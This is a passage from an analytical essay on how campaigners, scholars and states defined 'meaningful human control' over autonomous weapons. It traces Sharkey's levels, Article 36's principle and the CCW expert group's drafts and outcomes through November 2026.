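Amoroso and Tamburrini tried to combine the two approaches in their 2019 paper for ICRAC. They began with what human control is for. A human should be able to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, be accountable if the weapon breaks the law, and ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about people's lives. They then made levels 1 and 2 the default for all weapons. States could agree on exceptions in the form of "if-then" rules. The "if" part would describe the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its task, and the "then" part would state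 the level of control required. They suggested three kinds of exception:

- **Planned attacks.** Level 3 may be enough for a target that people have already identified and mapped. The operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed.
- **Places without civilians.** Level 3 may also be enough on the high seas or in a desert, once a person has confirmed that no civilians are there. The person who approves the attack can still check for enemies who are wounded or surrendering.
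- **Defence against missiles and shells.** Level 4 may be enough for systems such as the American Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS when they protect occupied sites or vehicles.

Loitering, swarming and machine learning would all be reasons for a higher level of human control, because they make a weapon harder to predict. Level 5 would remain unacceptable unless the limits on space and time were so tight that the operator was really choosing the targets, as with the line of tanks.

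For the vehicles scattered over a desert, this proposal falls between the other two. The weapon could find the vehicles, but a person would have to approve each target. A loitering munition searching for radars near a town would fall under the default, so a person would have to choose the radar.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal departs from Sharkey's verdicts of the year before by permitting levels 3 and 4 in some circumstances. His worry about automation bias also applies to it, because an operator who only has to confirm that nothing has changed is especially likely to assume that nothing has. To counter this bias, Amoroso and Tamburrini relied on training and explainable systems, but they acknowledged that the most capable machine-learning systems of the time were mostly not explainable.

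The default has one advantage over an open principle, which is that the strict rule still applies if states fail to agree on an exception, whereas there is no definite rule if they fail to agree on what "meaningful" requires. But countries that depend on missile defence would probably not accept the default until they had secured their exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini pointed out that armed forces sometimes want human choice for their own reasons. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only be used to find its own targets, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person choose the target with a laser.

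Article 36 has also added some fixed rules to its principle. In the 2019 paper on target profiles, Moyes suggested banning profiles that represent people and profiles that change while a weapon is in use. These rules would apply however small the area or short the time.

### Control spread across an organisation

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, raised an objection that applies to both positions. In *Autonomous weapons*, an ICRC blog post giving her own views, she argued that the debate focuses too much on the person operating the weapon. Her research drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

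Ekelhof described an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Other people have found the compound, confirmed that it is a lawful target, estimated the harm to civilians and recommended the bombs. The pilot receives the coordinates and flies to within range. A computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot presses a switch, and satellite signals guide the bombs to the target. The pilot never sees the target and makes no legal assessment of it. This looks much like the button-pressing that Article 36 condemns, yet it is a routine mission with a crewed aircraft. Ekelhof concluded that control is distributed among many people, and that the right question is whether the military organisation as a whole controls its important targeting decisions.

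The Dutch government took a similar idea further. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, it held that commanders can exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack, even if no human is involved after launch. They replied that this might work for targets that planners already know about, but that it does not work for targets that appear during the mission, especially with a weapon that loiters for a long time among civilians.

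Article 36 can accept most of what Ekelhof described. Roff and Moyes had already written that different people act at different points in the process, and Moyes added in his 2016 paper that their knowledge must "coalesce" into an informed judgement. It does so in the F-16 mission, because someone examined that particular compound and approved an attack on it. When a weapon searches an area for anything matching a profile, a large staff may share the planning without anyone judging the object that the weapon hits. Article 36 had said in 2013 that setting the parameters of a mission was not enough.

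The example is harder for Sharkey to accommodate. His conditions apply to "a commander or operator", so the person who deliberates need not be the pilot. But they also require full awareness of the target area when the attack begins and an ability to react to changes since the planning. A pilot above thick cloud has neither, and the planners may also lack a current view of the compound. Sharkey would have to say that this ordinary strike lacks meaningful human control, or accept that reliable earlier information can sometimes replace a current view. The second answer is more plausible for a fixed compound with few civilians nearby, but it would bring him closer to Article 36, because the amount of awareness required would then depend on the target and its surroundings.

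## How the Campaign used both ideas

The Campaign could use both positions. It used Article 36's phrase to state what it wanted from governments, and it gave its members Sharkey's levels of control to help them question what governments offered in reply.

### A positive way to ask for a ban

The campaigners who met in London in April 2013 agreed that humans must control attacks, but publicly they demanded a ban. *Campaigner’s Kit* (Hunt, 2019), a handbook for the Campaign's members with chapters by several member organisations, combined the two ideas. In its introduction, Mary Wareham described the goal as a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. She then gave a "positive way of framing this goal", which was to keep meaningful human control over weapons systems and the use of force. The updated edition of *Campaigner’s Kit* (Stop Killer Robots, February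 2020) kept her wording. Between the two editions, the number of states calling for a ban rose from 28 to 30.

Wareham's version drops Article 36's reference to individual attacks. Control over "weapons systems" could mean only that a commander approves a system's design and mission, the kind of loose assurance Article 36 had set out to prevent. But a demand for meaningful control could also cover weapons that Wareham's proposed ban would not. The ban applied to weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, which is Sharkey's level 5. It would not cover a system in which an officer approves a computer's choice of target within seconds, because the officer has intervened.

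Other contributors to the kit used the phrase in their own arguments. Bonnie Docherty and Matthew Griechen of Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued that weapons without meaningful human control would have difficulty telling civilians from soldiers and weighing proportionality. Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) was concerned that there would be no human judgement to counteract biased software, such as facial recognition that performs poorly on people of colour. Moyes had meant the undefined phrase for states with different views, but it also suited a coalition of lawyers, roboticists and feminist disarmament groups.

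### The levels as a test of governments' claims

Sharkey wrote his guidelines of April 2018 for diplomats and reworked them as a chapter for the kit. The explanation of human reasoning and the verdicts on the five levels are much the same in both. The chapter begins with phrases that states had used at the CCW, including "appropriate levels of human control", "person in the loop" and "the wider loop", and with the idea of one or two people operating a swarm. Sharkey granted that all of these are forms of human control, but he wanted campaigners to ask whether they let someone assess a target properly.

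Sharkey mainly changed how he presented the scheme. The five conditions he had called necessary in 2018 appear in the chapter only as a description of level 1, the ideal. He told campaigners that the levels were not "definitive or absolute" but "thought tools" for working out whether a new method of control "stacks up". He wrote that a method might fall between two levels or need a new one. This is easier to defend than the 2018 version, but he still called levels 3, 4 and 5 unacceptable without qualification, which is a strong conclusion to base on levels he did not consider definitive.

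Suppose a defence ministry announces that two people will control a swarm of fifty armed drones. A campaigner using the chapter would ask who picks the targets and what happens if the operators do nothing. If each drone proposes a target and waits for approval, the swarm is at level 3. If each drone strikes after twenty seconds unless someone objects, the swarm is at level 4. If the operators only choose an area and launch the drones, it is at level 5. The ministry could truthfully describe all three as human control. The campaigner should also ask how often the drones propose targets. If each drone proposes one every ten minutes and the two operators divide the work equally, each operator has an average of 24 seconds per decision.

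The method depends on details that armed forces may keep secret. Without those details, a campaigner can show that an assurance is incomplete but not that it is false.

### The treaty elements of 2019 and the present policy

In November 2019 the Campaign published *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which Docherty and the Harvard clinic had drafted. It proposed a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, prohibitions on certain weapons, and positive obligations to keep control over all other systems that select and engage targets. It divided meaningful human control into three groups of components:

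- **Decision-making.** The operator understands the surroundings and how the system works, including what it might identify as a target, and has enough time to deliberate.
- **Technology.** The system is predictable and reliable, can pass relevant information to the operator, and allows a human to intervene after activation.
- **Operation.** There are limits on where and for how long the system operates, on what it may target, and on the time between a human's legal assessment and the use of force.

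Much of this resembles what the two groups had already published. Time to deliberate is one of Sharkey's conditions and one of ICRAC's standards of 2014. Predictable technology and limits on area and duration are central to Article 36's papers of 2016 and 2017, and both groups wanted operators to understand the target area and have some means of intervening. Sharkey's five levels are absent. The drafters wrote that no single component was sufficient, that all of them could increase control, and that they often work together. This is closer to Article 36's thinking, in which a narrower target profile can make up for a larger area, than to Sharkey's fixed judgments on each way of dividing work between human and machine.

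The Campaign later made its policy more specific. It now calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or cannot be used with meaningful human control, and for rules to ensure such control over the rest. Moyes, who was a coordinator of the Campaign by 2021, had proposed something similar for Article 36 in 2019, when he suggested banning target profiles that represent people. The 2019 treaty elements had also allowed for such a ban, so the idea was not his alone.

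The newer policy is clearer than Sharkey's levels about automatic defences against missiles. These systems shoot at objects, and their users can limit where and when they operate, so they could remain in service under regulation.

### "Context-appropriate" control in the CCW text

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had a mandate for 2024 to 2026 to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. The November 2024 version included a ban on using LAWS without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A year later, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) still included the phrase,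 with judgement placed before control.

"Context-appropriate" matches Article 36's view that the control a user needs depends on the target and its surroundings. It fits poorly with Sharkey's scheme, where level 3 is unacceptable everywhere. It also implies a minimum for every context less clearly than "meaningful" does, so a government could argue that very little control is appropriate in some contexts. Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme, recorded in *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) that delegates were still debating the term's meaning in September 2025.

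The chair then moved the phrase elsewhere in the draft. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says this was because the second of the draft's five boxes covered existing IHL and the third obligations specific to LAWS. Placing human control in the third box implied that it was a new obligation, or at least a more specific one. This suited Article 36, which had always held that existing law was not enough, but it also gave governments that wanted no new law a reason to object.

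In March 2026, the United States delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many other delegations considered this insufficient. An officer who honestly believed an attack was lawful and planned it carefully could meet the American standard even if nobody could stop the weapon after launch. Article 36 had asked for control as well as judgement for this reason.

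Varella connected the American position with the US government's decision a few weeks earlier to designate the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its model in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The timing suggests a link, but some delegations also made a legal argument against the term "human control", saying that it does not appear in the text of IHL. Pakistan replied that safeguards should be judged by whether they can meet the challenges of this century.

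The Campaign kept to the older phrase. In its *Statement on Box V* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), delivered at the same session, it told delegates that there could be no meaningful accountability without meaningful human control. It still supported the chair's draft as a basis for a treaty. In September 2025, a group of 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on that basis. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

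### Paragraph 36 of the September 2026 report

By the summer of 2026 the chair had turned the rolling text into a draft report, with human judgement and control in paragraph 36. Docherty, now speaking for Human Rights Watch, described its components on 1 September in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon, so that a human could assess whether its use was lawful and ethical. Restrictions would apply to the scale of its use, the type of target, the time, the space and the number of engagements. Only a human could change the targets or the mission parameters, and it would have to be possible to deactivate or neutralise the system.

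Article 36 had argued for these restrictions on target, time and space since 2016. The limit on the number of engagements addresses Moyes's worry about a weapon that strikes many vehicles under one approval. The power to deactivate the system corresponds to Sharkey's demand for a means of aborting an attack. However, Docherty's summary does not mention time to deliberate or the operator's active mental part in the attack. The reference to a chain of command is closer to Ekelhof's view that control belongs to a whole organisation.

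Docherty also asked that "human" be linked to both "judgment" and "control". In the version that the group adopted by consensus on 4 September, the order of the words had changed. Just before adoption, Turkey referred to "control and human judgment", according to a United Nations transcript, and the chair used the same words when he later presented the report. In this order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", so a state could claim that an automatic safeguard supplies the control and a person supplies the judgement.

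Turkey also stated for the record that the phrase set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Neither example involves choosing a target for attack. But a state that applied the same reading to target selection would come close to the position Article 36 rejected in 2013, that setting a mission's parameters is enough.

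Russia took a different approach from the United States. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting a week after adoption, the Russian delegate called human control an important element in complying with IHL. But he said states should decide its forms and methods for themselves and saw no need for new restrictions. Horowitz and Scharre had warned in 2015 that a government could endorse an undefined phrase in this way without changing anything it does.

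### What remains of the levels

Neither Docherty's summary of paragraph 36 nor the chair's presentation of the report contains a ranking of levels, but Sharkey's question about who selects the target still appears in the text's definition of the weapons it covers. Aurel Sari explained in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that paragraph 25 describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

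This wording covers a system at level 4, because it attacks if the human does nothing. A system at level 3 seems to fall outside the definition if it cannot fire without approval. If it also has a fully automatic mode, it is probably covered, since the chair stressed that what matters is what a system can do. Software that only recommends targets to people would also fall outside the definition, although Sharkey rejected some uses of it and Guyot and Moyes have called for a halt to it. Sari was concerned that the definition might be too wide, because sensors and data-processing systems that are merely able to contribute to targeting might count as parts of an autonomous weapon.

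The chair also recorded an understanding about a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the people planning or carrying out an attack have identified. He distinguished this from a category of targets within which the system decides what to strike, and said that a system working from such a category is covered. This implies that a weapon sent against a group that people have picked out is not covered. Amoroso and Tamburrini drew nearly the same line in 2019 between a salvo at a known row of tanks and a missile searching a "kill box".

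### What the Campaign's members and the Red Cross found missing

Docherty wanted the prohibitions to cover autonomous weapons that target people, as the Campaign's policy does, and to include references to human rights law, but she was willing to leave both for later negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross pressed harder for a ban on weapons that target people in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It had difficulty imagining realistic combat in which using these weapons would not carry a significant risk of violating IHL, because the people struck might be civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. Its proposed ban would cover any system whose target profile represents one or more people.

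The ICRC also objected that the draft no longer included an earlier rule limiting LAWS to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus is a military objective only while it carries soldiers. A weapon programmed to hit the bus in the morning might strike it in the afternoon, when it is full of civilians. A tank is far less likely to become a civilian object between programming and strike.

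There were further losses in the final week. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. Human Rights Watch still judged the adopted report a sufficient foundation for negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### The November 2026 conference

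The parties to the CCW met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules, and most countries supported work towards a treaty. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Stop Killer Robots called this a "watered-down mandate".

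*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed during the final night. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. By his account, the text on the screen at about two in the morning would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer promised that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and both were gone by half past three.

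Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to act outside the CCW. Wareham had described this approach in the 2019 kit. After the CCW failed to deal adequately with landmines and cluster munitions, willing governments negotiated treaties elsewhere to ban them, though not all the major military powers signed.
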